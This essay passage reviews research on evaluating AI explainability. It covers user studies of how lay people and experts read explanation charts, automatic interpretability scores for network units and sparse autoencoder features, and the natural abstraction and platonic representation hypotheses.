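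How much weight the missing effects deserve depends on how large an effect the experiment could have found. Nimmo and colleagues calculated that they had a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect size of 0.15. If this is f², the usual measure for regressions, it converts into a share of the differences between people's scores as follows:

R² = f² / (1 + f²) = 0.15 / 1.15 ≈ 0.13

The experiment would therefore almost certainly have detected a set of traits that together accounted for 13 percent of the differences in scores, but it would often have missed a set that accounted for 5 percent. A bank with a million customers might care about the smaller effect, but it would be of little use for predicting whether a particular customer will understand a letter.

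The finding about experience with AI is less informative, partly because the participants had similar levels of experience. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their experience at 3.15 on average, and nearly all of them gave ratings between 1 and 4. The explanations were also easy to read. In one example, an insult had a weight of 0.829 and no other word had more than 0.030, so anyone who knows English can see which word mattered. According to the published equation, a typical 36-year-old scored about 11 out of 15. A harder chart might have produced larger differences between the same people.

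Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay people may be more alike than different, and that researchers should first study larger divisions, such as the one between data scientists and the public. The result suggests that a model of the receiver has to contain information that helps predict what that person will understand. A profile of someone's gender and personality is an explicit model of her, but the designer of this program could have learned almost nothing from it about what she would understand.

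### Bare numbers from a robot

In a case study in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), Ehsan and Riedl found hints of one of these larger divisions, with people from a technical background differing from others in how understandable they found an explanation. They proposed giving both groups the same explanation. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues did this in *The Who in XAI* (2024) with 96 students from a university course on AI and 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of programming or AI. A test confirmed the gap in knowledge, and the groups were similar in age and education.

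Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. All three robots made the same moves, some successful and some not, and differed only in what they displayed while moving. One gave a reason for each move in ordinary language, one only announced the move ("I will move right"), and one displayed a row of unlabeled numbers. The numbers were Q-values, a program's estimates of how good each available action is. The program controlling the robots always chose the action with the highest Q-value, but nobody told the participants this or which number belonged to which action.

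Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including understandability, intelligence and how much confidence they had in each. The robot that gave reasons did best overall in both groups, but the groups differed on the other two. The odds of a higher ranking for the robot with the numbers were about 2.15 times as great among the AI students as among people without an AI background. For the robot that announced its moves, the odds were about 1.99 times as great among people without an AI background as among the students. The students ranked the number robot as more intelligent but less understandable than the announcing robot. People without an AI background found no robot clearly more intelligent than the others.

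Ehsan and colleagues report that both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers, though for different reasons, and that the students were more prone to it. The students tended to associate numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking and to think they might use them to diagnose the robot. Some of the others took their inability to follow the numbers as a sign that the robot was clever. Both groups saw the same display and neither could know what it meant, so each interpreted it through its own ideas about what numbers are for.

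This difference is mainly one of background knowledge, but the students' knowledge did not help them read the numbers correctly. They had studied the kind of learning program that produces Q-values, but nothing in the unlabelled row showed which number belonged to which action. Their training seems to have given them an expectation instead. *Sensible AI* (2022) reviews other evidence that experience with machine learning creates expectations that lead people to rely on explanations too much or too little. The comparison is also imperfect, because people who enrol in an AI course probably differ from people who do paid tasks online in ways other than what the course taught them.

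Ehsan and colleagues mention a workplace example in which technical training did change what people got from a number. Business analysts used a system's accuracy score to judge whether the system was good or bad, while data scientists used it to learn about different types of error. The two professions also want such a score for different purposes, so the example does not separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of purpose.

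### Feeling that one understands

The rankings of the robots are evidence of what people thought of the explanations, not of what they understood. The ordinary-language reasons came from a separate program that generates plausible accounts of a robot's behaviour, as though a person were thinking aloud. The robot actually chose each move because that move had the highest Q-value. So the sentences that participants ranked highest for understandability did not describe how the robot chose. Someone could find every sentence clear and still be unable to predict the next move.

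People's ratings of their own understanding also depend on how easily they are satisfied. Suppose two applicants each study the bank's chart and correctly predict six of the bank's next ten decisions. One is easily satisfied and rates her understanding at 5 out of 5, while the other, a cautious accountant, rates hers at 2, although they understand the chart equally well. If accountants as a group are cautious, a survey would make them appear to understand the chart less well than other people, and surveying more people would make that result look more certain.

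How well people think they understand a program can be almost unrelated to how well they do when tested on it. In the experiment with the toxic comments, the correlation between the two was 0.014, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. With 149 people, chance could move this figure by about 0.16 in either direction, so a strong link is very unlikely. The correlation may be low partly because participants rated their understanding with a single question, which is a crude measure. Their trust in the program was weakly related to how well they felt they understood it and not noticeably related to their test scores.

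People's ratings of difficulty sometimes match their performance. Lage and colleagues' participants rated rules as harder to use when the rules took them longer. But participants earned a fixed payment for the job, so slower questions lowered their hourly pay, and the researchers warn that this alone could explain the match.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explained a model's decisions, with and without added text written by a language model. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26 points. The gain was largest for people who had seen the fewest such charts before. These people may have learned the most from the text, or its fluent prose may have reassured them the most. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that they did not objectively measure how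 well people understood the models, so the ratings cannot be used to tell which explanation is correct.

Researchers have to ask questions with right and wrong answers to find out what people understand. Asking for predictions is a natural choice, because someone who understands a model should be able to anticipate at least some of what it does. But a person who guesses that the bank will reject most applicants may predict well without learning anything from the chart.

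### Reading what is not there

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, asked people questions about prediction and tested whether they knew when a chart did not contain the answer. They first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The interviewees studied the case of "Alex", who had asked for a higher credit limit and received a score of 31 from a neural network.

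One chart showed how much each of Alex's details had raised or lowered his score. The interviewees read the chart correctly, but four of them also used it to work out how the score would change if a detail changed. One argued that because three details had lowered the score, their values must be low and Alex should increase them.

The chart does not show whether another loan would raise or lower an applicant's score. Suppose the network gives the best scores to people with three loans and lower scores to people with more or fewer. An applicant with one loan and an applicant with six might both see a bar showing that their loans took 8 points off, even though another loan would raise the first applicant's score and lower the second's.

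A second type of chart used individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves to show how Alex's score would change if one detail varied while the rest stayed fixed. All nine interviewees could use the curves to predict the effect of a change. But all nine also tried to infer from the shape of the curves which factors had mattered most for his present score, and assumed that the curves would hold for other applicants.

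Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because a reader needs to know hidden details of how the chart was made to tell what follows from it. Showing the interviewees several charts at once did not reliably correct them. One had inferred from the curves which factors mattered most, found that another chart seemed to support this, and took that as proof that the curves could show which factors mattered most.

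The main experiment had 316 participants, mostly with little knowledge of AI. Some worked with the bar chart and others with the curves. Within each half, Xuan and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three kinds of preparation. The first group only saw sample charts with a short note on what they showed. The second could also question a chatbot, which explained why if the chart could not answer a question. The third had a chatbot that also offered a different chart that did contain the answer. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants, without a chatbot. For six of these questions, the correct response was that one cannot tell from the chart. The table shows the percentage of those six that people got right.

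| Preparation | Bar chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Sample charts and a note | 28.7 | 16.4 |
| Chatbot that explains the chart's limits | 49.7 | 34.3 |
| Chatbot that also offers another chart | 65.7 | 60.6 |

Scores also rose on the four questions that the chart did answer. With the bar chart, they went from 67.6 percent with the note alone to 80.4 percent with the full chatbot, and they rose with the curves too. If people had improved simply by learning to answer "cannot tell" more often, they should have done worse on these questions. Despite the higher scores, ratings of how easy the charts were to understand did not differ significantly between the groups.

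Of all these experiments, this one most clearly isolates background knowledge. Everyone who worked with the curves saw the same curves in the test, and random assignment made the groups similar on average in eyesight, vocabulary and everything else except what they had just learned about the chart. That difference in knowledge more than tripled the share of correct answers to the questions that the curves could not settle. However, people with a chatbot spent about six minutes longer on the study than those without one, so extra practice with the charts may account for part of the gain.

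The chatbot worked from a stored description of each chart, which included a list of misreadings that had come up in the interviews with nine people. This list is a small explicit model of how receivers misread the charts, and it contains nothing about any individual's age or personality. Xuan and colleagues did not test a version without the list, so the experiment does not show how much it contributed.

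They did not compare lay people with experts either. They cite earlier work in which data scientists misused interpretability tools and practitioners' expectations of bar charts like Alex's did not match how the underlying methods work. General training in machine learning may therefore be a poor predictor of who will read such a chart correctly. An applicant who has just learned what the bars leave out might read them better than an engineer who doesn't know.

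## Automatic scores checked against people

Xuan and colleagues needed 316 people to compare two kinds of chart, and a bank that redesigned its chart would have to recruit more. Engineers would much prefer a proxy score, which predicts how well people will understand something and which a program can compute without asking anyone. If structure alone determines whether a representation is interpretable, a program should be able to compute such a score without any information about people. Researchers have checked several such scores against people's performance, as well as scores in which a program stands in for a person.

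### Topics that fit well but make little sense

A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, such as "loan", "credit" and "debt". Researchers used to judge these models mainly by their statistical fit, which is how much probability a model gives to documents it has not seen. Many assumed that a model with a good fit would also have meaningful topics.

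Jonathan Chang, Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested this assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). They took five of a topic's most probable words, added a word from a different topic, and asked people to find the intruder. People can easily spot "violin" in "loan, credit, violin, interest, debt, bank". If a topic's own words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and are right about one time in six. The study compared three kinds of model, and people did worst on topics from the one that generally had the best fit.

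Finding an intruder has since become a common test. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language programs, lists it among the usual ways to check whether an explanation is useful to people. Later topic scores also reflected a little of what readers know, by counting how often a topic's main words occur together in a large collection of text such as Wikipedia. These scores agreed better with people's judgments at first, but Hoyle, Goyal and colleagues, in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), found that such a score could differ clearly between newer models that people judged about equally good.

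### Faces behind a mask

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, gave the same pictures to people and to a neural network. The network classified photographs of faces as happy or angry. Three explanation methods ranked the pixels of each photograph by how much they mattered to the network's answer. Biessmann and Refiano then hid all but the highest-ranked pixels, leaving 5 to 60 percent of each photograph visible.

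Sixty-two participants each labelled 300 masked photographs "happy", "angry" or "I don't know". For the automatic score, the network classified the masked photographs. People consistently did best with a method called guided backpropagation, less well with layer-wise relevance propagation, and worst with the plain gradient. The network's results gave no consistent order, and the plain gradient came first with some masks.

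Biessmann and Refiano conclude that the two kinds of score are not correlated, but they compared only how two tests rank three methods and did not report a correlation coefficient. The network was also poor at its job. A longer version of the study, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), shows that it classified about 59 percent of 114 unmasked faces correctly. Since 69 of the faces were happy, answering "happy" every time would have been right in

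69/114 ≈ 61 percent of cases.

A network this weak would give erratic results on masked photographs however good the masks were.

The participants' results also need careful interpretation, because people can recognise a smile without understanding the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues found that the pictures from guided backpropagation hardly change when a network's trained weights are replaced with random ones. The method mostly traces outlines in the photograph, which help people recognise the face but reveal little about the network. The participants' accuracy therefore measured how readable the masked picture was, while the network's accuracy came closer to measuring faithfulness, so there was no strong reason to expect the two to agree.

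### Guessing what a unit responds to

A much larger experiment tested whether people could understand single units, the small components of a network that each respond to a picture with a number called an activation. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed participants nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. Participants also saw two new pictures, one from each extreme, and had to choose the one that activated the unit strongly. The choice is easy if, for example, all nine strongly activating pictures contain wheels and only one of the new pictures does.

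The unit's interpretability score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 0.5. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people for 767 units in nine networks. About 76,000 responses remained after they excluded people who seemed inattentive or took part more than once. When the eighteen reference pictures were photographs, each network's average score was around 0.8. Newer and larger networks scored no higher than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, but scores varied considerably between units in the same network.

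Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then looked for features of a unit's activity that would predict these differences. Sparseness had no meaningful relation to people's scores, whether measured by how much of each picture left the unit inactive or by how many pictures left it entirely inactive. It was a candidate because a unit that responds to few pictures might respond to something specific that people could spot. Local contrast was another candidate, since a response concentrated in one part of a picture might be easier to identify. Its rank correlation with people's scores was between −0.24 and 0.14, depending on the network.

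Some structural scores may still work despite these failures. In Lage and colleagues' experiments with rules about aliens, the number of new concepts roughly predicted how much longer people would take. But sparseness and contrast don't measure what is in the pictures. One unit may respond only to wheels, and another, just as sparse, to an odd mixture of wheels, faces and lettering. A person can see the difference at a glance, but a count of how often each unit is active doesn't show it.

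People's scores also depended on the test. When the two new photographs came from slightly less extreme parts of the unit's range, accuracy fell sharply, and the units that had been easiest for people were not necessarily still the easiest. A score of 0.8 therefore measures how well people recognise what activates a unit most, not whether they can predict its response to an ordinary photograph.

### A program takes the test

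The experiment cost about $12,000 for 767 units, and a single network can have many thousands. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, replaced the participants with a simple program. It chose whichever of the two new photographs was the closest match to any of the nine strongly activating ones. It measured similarity with LPIPS, an existing measure of how alike two pictures look.

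Klindt and colleagues used a statistic called AUC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well the program's choices matched people's. The highest AUC was 0.71, in the early layers of one network, where units tend to respond to simple things such as edges. The match was worse in later layers.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, improved on this with their Machine Interpretability Score. Their program also uses the weakly activating pictures, and it uses a newer similarity measure, DreamSim. For each new photograph, it takes the average similarity to the nine strong pictures and subtracts the average similarity to the nine weak ones. Suppose the results are:

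photograph A: 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30

photograph B: 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05

The difference of 0.30 − (−0.05) = 0.35 favors A. A formula with one adjustable number converts this difference into the program's probability of choosing correctly. The unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 such pairs. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel set the adjustable number using people's results for 5 percent of the units.

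The correlation between the program's scores and people's scores was 0.80 for individual units and 0.98 for the averages of whole networks. The figure of 0.80 is about as high as the data allow, because only about 30 people judged each unit. If people choose correctly 80 percent of the time, chance alone will typically shift the result of 30 answers by

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.07.

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimated that with this much noise even a perfect score would reach only about 0.82.

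They also made predictions in advance. They selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks and tested them with 236 new participants. As predicted, people did better on high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on low-scoring units. The correlation was 0.85, although selecting only extreme cases tends to raise a correlation. The program could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants.

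The program stands in for an average participant, so a correct prediction of a unit's score does not show which people will understand the unit, just as the bank's average test result does not show which people will understand its chart.

### A model of the receiver, or better features

The scores that contained a stand-in for a person did much better than sparseness and contrast on the same human data.

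| Score | What it uses | Correlation with people's scores for single units |
|---|---|---|
| Local contrast | How concentrated a unit's response is within a picture | −0.24 to 0.14 |
| Program with LPIPS | Picture similarity from an older network | 0.50 |
| Program with DISTS | Picture similarity from another older network | 0.70 |
| Program with DreamSim | Picture similarity from several modern networks, adjusted to human judgements | 0.80 |

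DreamSim fits the definition of a model of the receiver, and the program may succeed because it contains this model. DreamSim describes in software one human ability, judging how alike two pictures are. Its designers adjusted it until its results matched people's judgements. It includes nothing about vocabulary, background knowledge or purpose, but participants needed little of these to match pictures.

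Another explanation is that DreamSim has better features, meaning that its networks pick out more of what is in a picture. DreamSim combines several modern networks trained on large collections, while LPIPS and DISTS each use one older network. LPIPS and DISTS were also partly fitted to human judgements, so all three measures contain some information about people. The rise from 0.50 to 0.80 could come from better features, a closer fit to people, or both.

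Some evidence favours better features. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compared several general-purpose image networks with people's judgements of which concepts are similar, as part of a set of studies with more than 218 participants. Among CLIP networks, which learn from captioned pictures, the newer and more capable ones matched people's judgements more closely. This doesn't require training on similarity judgements, but people wrote most of the captions, so even these networks learn a good deal about the distinctions people draw.

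A direct test would run the program on the same 767 units with DreamSim's networks before and after their adjustment to human judgements. If both versions reached about 0.80, better features would be enough for this task without an explicit model of the receiver. If the unadjusted version fell well short, the adjustment would explain the higher score. The human responses are public, so the test would need no new participants.

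The two explanations also lead to different expectations about future networks. If networks learn to detect patterns that people miss, a score with better features would rate a unit as interpretable even when nobody could tell what it responds to. A good model of the receiver would not, because it would include people's limits. *SemanticLens* reports that its measures often outperformed the participants, and suggests that computed measures can be more reliable than people. That may well be true for finding patterns, but a score meant to predict what people will understand is wrong when it detects patterns they miss.

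### Language models as readers

For networks that process text, language models usually take the place of people in writing and testing explanations. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). One model reads passages that strongly activate a unit and writes a short description, such as "words about debt". A second model, given only the description, predicts how strongly the unit will respond to each word of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Bills and colleagues also asked people to compare explanations. People tended to prefer the explanation with the higher score, and did so more consistently when the scores were further apart.

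Researchers now mostly apply such scores to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They hope that each feature will have a single meaning. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues made the test require less computation by asking simpler questions. For example, a model reads a feature's description and a passage, then answers whether the feature is active in that passage.

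A language model is a much broader stand-in than DreamSim, since it has a vocabulary and a great deal of background knowledge. It is probably too broad to represent most people, because it uses all of that knowledge by default and has not been told which reader to stand in for. If a description reads "Latin nouns in the ablative case", a language model may predict the feature's activity very well, but a loan applicant who never studied Latin could not use the description.

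Some comparisons with people are very small. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) asked four people and two language models to rate sets of pictures that three methods had generated for 100 features. The raters did not know which method had made each set, and the people and both models gave the highest ratings to the same method. This gives some support for using language models to rank methods, but it doesn't show that they can predict which individual features people will understand.

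### A score from a theory of learning

*Measuring algorithmic interpretability* (Lalor and Guo, 2022) describes the receiver most explicitly. Its score is based on cognitive load theory, which holds that people can work with only a few items at a time but can treat a familiar combination as one item. The score depends on how many elements an algorithm has, how much they interact, and what a group of users already knows.

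For example, suppose a shop sells 4 items at $2, 1 at $3 and 2 at $5. Its revenue is

(4 × 2) + (1 × 3) + (2 × 5) = 21 dollars.

The dot product of two three-item lists is found by multiplying them item by item and adding the results. Someone who knows this operation can treat it as a single step, while others have to follow three multiplications and two additions. The same algorithm can therefore have different scores for different groups.

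Lalor and Guo argue that a score based on theory can help explain why one algorithm is harder than another, while a study with users only shows that it is. They show that their score has four useful properties, including that a program can compute it and that it applies to any algorithm, but none of the four is a correlation with how well people understand an algorithm. So the score with the most explicit model of its receiver has less evidence behind it than a program that only compares pictures, and it can't show whether a theory of learning predicts people's understanding better than a simpler score would. Someone also has to find out what each group of users knows, so a bank would need its applicants again.

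### High scores from random networks

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the explain-and-test method to language networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing, yet the features that sparse autoencoders found in them scored similarly to features from trained networks.

A likely reason is that text has structure of its own. A random network still responds differently to different words, so a sparse autoencoder can find a feature that is active only on the word "loan", and "the word 'loan'" is then a correct and easily understood description. The high score is fair if it measures only whether someone can describe the feature, but it is a serious problem if researchers treat it as evidence of what the network has learned, which is usually what they want to know. A random network is therefore a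 useful control. If features from a trained network score 0.75 and those from a random one score 0.72, most of the 0.75 is not due to training.

The picture-matching score has a milder form of this problem. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found that an untrained network already scored above chance, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. People could also match pictures by colour, so that score may be right. The average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training pictures, then fell as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest the network first learns simple features, such as colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to recognise.

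### Rare features and dominant ones

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, identify other ways in which a score can mislead. One concerns rare features. Suppose a feature is active on only 0.01 percent of words, some of them mentions of Socrates and the rest mentions of Los Angeles. If the test uses 1,000 words chosen at random, the chance that the feature is active on none of them is

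0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90.

In that case, a model that always answers "inactive" is right every time regardless of the description, and the test cannot reveal that the feature has two unrelated meanings.

Another problem is that most evaluations give every feature equal weight. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders, with between 4,000 and 128,000 features each. The ten most frequently active features typically made up 7.8 percent of the activity on an input, and in some cases more than 30 percent. Suppose an autoencoder has 10,000 features and only its ten most active are impossible to understand. An unweighted evaluation would rate 99.9 percent of its features as interpretable, although someone trying to explain an answer would often encounter the other ten. Zhang and Wang found that the features contributing most to the activity were less interpretable than the rest. They propose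 a score that accounts for each feature's contribution.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* objects that, under the explain-and-test method, a feature can score badly either because it is hard to understand or because the model wrote a bad description of a clear feature. The paper instead tests features directly, without descriptions. In one test, a version of the find-the-intruder task, a language model looks for the one passage that does not activate the feature.

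### Tests that bring people back

No single score has replaced the older ones. The same paper describes the consensus about which tests to use as weak. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, still counts evaluation among the field's open problems and proposes a common framework for it.

Some researchers have gone back to testing people and use programs only to score the answers. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) recruited about 440 people to study features of image networks. In one task, participants clicked where in a picture they expected a feature to be active. A click scored above chance if the activation there was higher than the picture's average. In another task, they described the feature in their own words, and a program measured how well each description matched nine pictures. Replacing that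 program with six others gave similar results, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.94.

This arrangement removes the need to predict what people will understand, because the participants show it themselves. The program still has to interpret each description, but that is easier than simulating the person who wrote it. The researchers also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Agreement shows that people see the same thing in the pictures, but they can all be wrong about what the feature responds to. If every picture shows a dog in the snow, most people will write "dog", even if the feature responds to the snow.

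## What machines and people take from the same material

If every capable learner, human or machine, divided the world into the same concepts, a bank would not need to study its applicants. Its engineers could describe a model's concepts once, and anyone with enough ability would recognise them. Showing that learners share concepts in this way is probably the most promising empirical route to the property view. Researchers can test for it by giving two learners the same material and comparing what each learns.

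Training can remove some differences between learners but not others. A first-year student who sees only grey smudges in an X-ray can learn in a few years to see the fracture a radiologist sees, but no training will let either of them see ultraviolet light. If machines and people differ only in what they extract without training, teaching can close the gap, but if people cannot extract something at all, somebody has to translate it into a form they can perceive.

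### Natural abstractions

A litre of air contains roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules. A full description needs three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity, or about 1.5 × 10²³ numbers. Someone who wants to know whether its container will burst needs only a few, such as the temperature and the pressure.

The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises from cases like this. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) set out a project to test whether most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural" in this sense. The hypothesis makes one claim about the world and one about learners. The first is that the information about a thing that matters far away from it usually fits into a short summary, and that most human concepts are such summaries. The second is that a wide range of learners, however they are built, will arrive at approximately the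 same concepts. Wentworth argues that something like the first claim has to hold fairly often, because otherwise science would not work the way it does.

*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of this research, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from one mathematical account of what those abstractions are. In that account, abstractions are information repeated across many separate parts of a system. The temperature of the air is an example, because any cubic centimetre is enough to estimate it. The review formally proves several of the theoretical results but criticises the project's progress and methods.

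The long-term goal is an algorithm that would find the abstractions in an environment and write them down in a standard format, which Wentworth calls an "abstraction thermometer". It would supply the list of concepts that the property view needs, without consulting any receiver. But what matters far away depends partly on who is there and what they want. A carpenter and a picture framer can stand equally far from a rectangle and summarise it differently. People with very similar brains also use different concepts. Languages divide up colours differently, and a cook and a botanist classify tomatoes differently.

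A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the cook could learn the botanist's concept in a minute. That seems right, and it means these cases show differences only in what people extract without training. The hypothesis can then stand as a claim about which concepts are learnable, but a writer still needs to know which ones a reader has already learned. A shared concept also doesn't guarantee a readable code, as the jumbled temperature readings showed.

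### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks with different designs, goals and training data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows in that both reflect the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should end up with a similar model of that world.

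"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect the representations in different neural networks to become more alike. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this bias may grow with size.

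There is also a proof of convergence for an idealised world, in which networks learn which observations tend to occur together. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, the pictures occur together with the same probabilities as the sentences, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences learn the same similarities. In the real world, thousands of different photographs fit the caption "a dog on a beach", so the proof doesn't directly apply.

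Huh and colleagues compared image networks with language networks by measuring how often the same items are neighbours in both. Researchers can't compare two networks variable by variable, because the networks may have different numbers of variables and there is no known match between them. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, the method lists the ten most similar pictures according to an image network and the ten most similar captions according to a language network. The score is the share of items on both lists, counting a picture and its caption as one item, averaged over all the pictures. If the lists for a photograph of a harbour have two items in common, its score is 2/10 = 0.2.

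Among 78 image networks, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language networks were also more similar to image networks, although the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01 (10/1,024), so the networks do share something. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference.

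One example in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares machine representations with human perception. The paper arranges colours by how often they occur together in photographs, and compares the result with arrangements that language models learn from text. Both roughly match how similar people perceive the colours to be. This is encouraging for colour, but colour is a single concept, and psychologists already had a good map of how people perceive it.

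### Corrections to the scores

Some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways in which large networks can appear more similar than they are. The first affects scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all the items at once. When networks have many variables and researchers use few items, CKA is well above zero even for two sets of random numbers. The second arises when researchers search for the best match between layers, the successive stages of a network. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 possible pairs, and two with 30 layers each have 900, so the best score tends to be higher by chance for the deeper networks.

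Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, and to repeat the whole calculation many times. They use the score that only about 5 percent of the shuffled results exceed as the new zero. If s is the original score and τ is this threshold, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. An original score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.10/0.60 ≈ 0.17.

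Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image networks. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language network's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as networks improve, they agree more on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 items, a picture of a car may be one of only a few pictures of vehicles, so two networks can have the same neighbours for it because there is nothing closer. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour in an image network may be a car in the same pose, while the nearest in a language network may be a caption about the same model of car. When they increased the collection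 from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for one pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from 1.35 shared neighbours per picture to about one for every twelve pictures.

The larger collection alone does not seem to explain this, because pairs of image networks, and pairs of language networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. Agreement between image and language networks held steady when the neighbourhood grew with the collection to always cover 1 percent of the items. The earlier studies used ten neighbours out of 1,024 items, which is also about 1 percent, so they had measured agreement about broad categories.

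The captions might have left out details that the pictures show, so Koepke and colleagues tested longer ones. Agreement between image and language networks rose until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two image networks. Within each medium, the networks arranged the details consistently. So image and language networks seem to differ in how they organise details as well as in which details they receive. This difference is in what the networks extract from their usual training. A language network might be able to learn the image networks' arrangement, but nobody trained these networks to do so.

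The trend towards agreement may also be weakening. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language networks. The recent ones that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge agreed with an image network less closely than the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued when the language networks' performance was measured on tests closer to predicting ordinary text.

Other work from 2026 disputes what the scores mean. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that measures of neighbours and measures such as CKA differ both in what they compare and in the size of the neighbourhoods they cover, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. The networks' shared design must therefore account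 for much of their similarity, and training made them less alike.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes that there is still no consensus on what networks are supposed to be converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical difficulty, the disjunction problem. If two networks respond in the same way to every horse, and also to cows seen at night, their perfect agreement does not settle whether they represent horses, with some errors, or a category of horses and night-time cows. No similarity score can settle this, so a person who labels the response "horse" has to decide which it is.

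### Agreement between machines and agreement with people

Even if all networks agreed completely, people might still see things differently. Most large networks learn from overlapping collections of text and photographs, so they may make the same mistakes, as two students who used the same textbook often do. People wrote the text and decided what to photograph, so networks may resemble people partly because they learn from people's choices. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge the influence of designers, who often aim for systems that reason and perform as humans do. They expect no convergence between systems that each do one narrow job, such as predicting the structure of proteins.

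*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the representation that networks approach, then larger networks, and networks trained on more tasks or on several media, should match recordings of brain activity better. This is a fair test of the hypothesis, but a match would not show that a person could recognise or name what a network has learned, because people have no access to much of what their brains do.

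The broad categories on which networks agree are probably the ones that people find easiest, such as cars and dogs. For those, an engineer may be able to rely on shared concepts without modeling the receiver. The harder cases are patterns that machines use but people don't notice.

### Patterns that people do not notice

Adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog can make a network classify it as a cat, even though people see no change. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example, and many thought it exploited a defect in the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the faint pattern is often real evidence about the label.

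They define a feature f as any number computed from a picture x, adjusted so that its average is zero. Let the label y be 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after an opponent has made the worst possible small change δ to each picture:

useful: E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

robust: E[ min over small δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

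Suppose the shape of the ears gives an average of 0.8, and a small change can lower it by 0.1, to 0.7. That feature is robust. Now suppose a faint texture gives an average of 0.3, and a small change can lower it by 0.5, to −0.2. The texture is useful on ordinary photographs, but an opponent can turn it into evidence for the wrong answer.

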